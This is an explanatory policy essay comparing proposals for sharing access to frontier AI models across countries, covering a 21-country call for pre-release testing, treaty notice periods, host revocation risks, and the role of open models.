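On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for compulsory testing of the most capable AI models before release, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. They also said that countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trustworthy evaluations of AI.

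That would help a government judge a predictor's safety, but it wouldn't let the country's scientists ask the predictor questions. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. They had no authority over the United States and China, which didn't sign and where most of the leading developers are based.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What members share | Who qualifies | Who decides | Who can revoke access | Progress by late 2026 |
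|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership, central access | Use of a jointly built model | Users in member countries | US government | US government | A proposal |
| Belfield's partnership, national copies | The model itself | Licensed companies and agencies | US government, then each licensee | The US can withhold updates | A proposal |
| An allied project without the US | Computing and models | Researchers in member countries | The members | The members, though the US could withhold chips | A proposal |
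| G7 trusted partners | Use of American companies' models | Countries or companies | US government | US government | Talks, but no joint scheme |
| The 21-country call | Expertise and evaluations | Countries in every region | Undecided | Undecided | A joint statement |

Canada and Germany have agreed to fund Scientist AI. If it works, someone will still have to decide which other countries' researchers may use it.

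### Models that belong to companies

One objection to these proposals is that governments can't share models they don't own. Companies built the leading models, and Belfield estimates that buying those companies would cost trillions of dollars. He proposes giving them a reason to join the partnership by letting them profit from it and steering the newest chips towards it. He concedes that this could cut the number of leading projects from about four to one, which would concentrate power and might reduce experimentation.

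Sharing answers is much easier, because governments can buy them. If ten countries split the computing bill for all 50,000 requests in the running example, each would pay $3.25 million a year. The companies would need to agree, and some of their leaders favour international cooperation. At the Evian summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*), but agreeing on rules is different from sharing models. A company might also sell answers from its released models while keeping a stronger one for its own discoveries, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem.

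### Promises that a host can break

Another objection is that the host government can override any promise of access, as Washington did with a ban in June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries, who were presumably among the foreigners the United States had most reason to trust.

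A treaty would make it harder for the host to end access, especially if the host approved exports in advance and promised long notice. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving a treaty that restricts AI development. This is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. He chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long.

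A treaty on shared access should require longer notice before access ends, because a state that loses access has to replace it. The fastest planned construction of a much larger data centre takes 12 months, according to Finke, so a year would be reasonable. The host should still be able to suspend the service for a couple of weeks in an emergency, such as the discovery of a serious flaw. An independent official would have to approve any extension.

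The host could still break the treaty. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, even though the UN doesn't recognise its withdrawal. Members therefore need to supply something the host would find hard to replace. If Dutch and Taiwanese companies supplied equipment and chips for the predictor's next upgrade, the host would risk losing them by cutting off the Netherlands or Taiwan. A member that supplied only money would have less protection, especially if the host could easily replace the money.

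### Slow public projects and free models

A shared system might also fall behind private ones. Belfield expects governments to buy chips more slowly than companies do, and his pilot would miss a generation of them. Many scientists would still be better off with a slightly worse system they could rely on. If the best private model were worth 60 but available only 60% of the time when needed, its expected value would be 36, compared with 45 for a shared model worth 50 and available 90% of the time. The comparison would be different for a mathematician racing to solve a famous problem, who may gain nothing from an answer that arrives second.

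The most serious objection to a shared system may be that researchers won't need it if they can download something nearly as good. In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers linked openness in AI with broader access, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. A country can get an open model without joining anything, and nobody can revoke its copy. Chinese models also give countries an alternative that American export controls don't cover. These models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, although they probably won't match Mythos 5 soon, according to German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

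Developers of open models could stop publishing their best ones at any time, for commercial reasons or because their governments told them to. Researchers would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would gradually go out of date. Any dangerous knowledge in an open model would also be available to everyone, not only to vetted virologists. Governments could therefore use open models for most questions and negotiate shared access to a closed model for the rest. The shared system would be most useful for sensitive biology and for problems so hard that only a model a few months ahead of the open ones could solve them.
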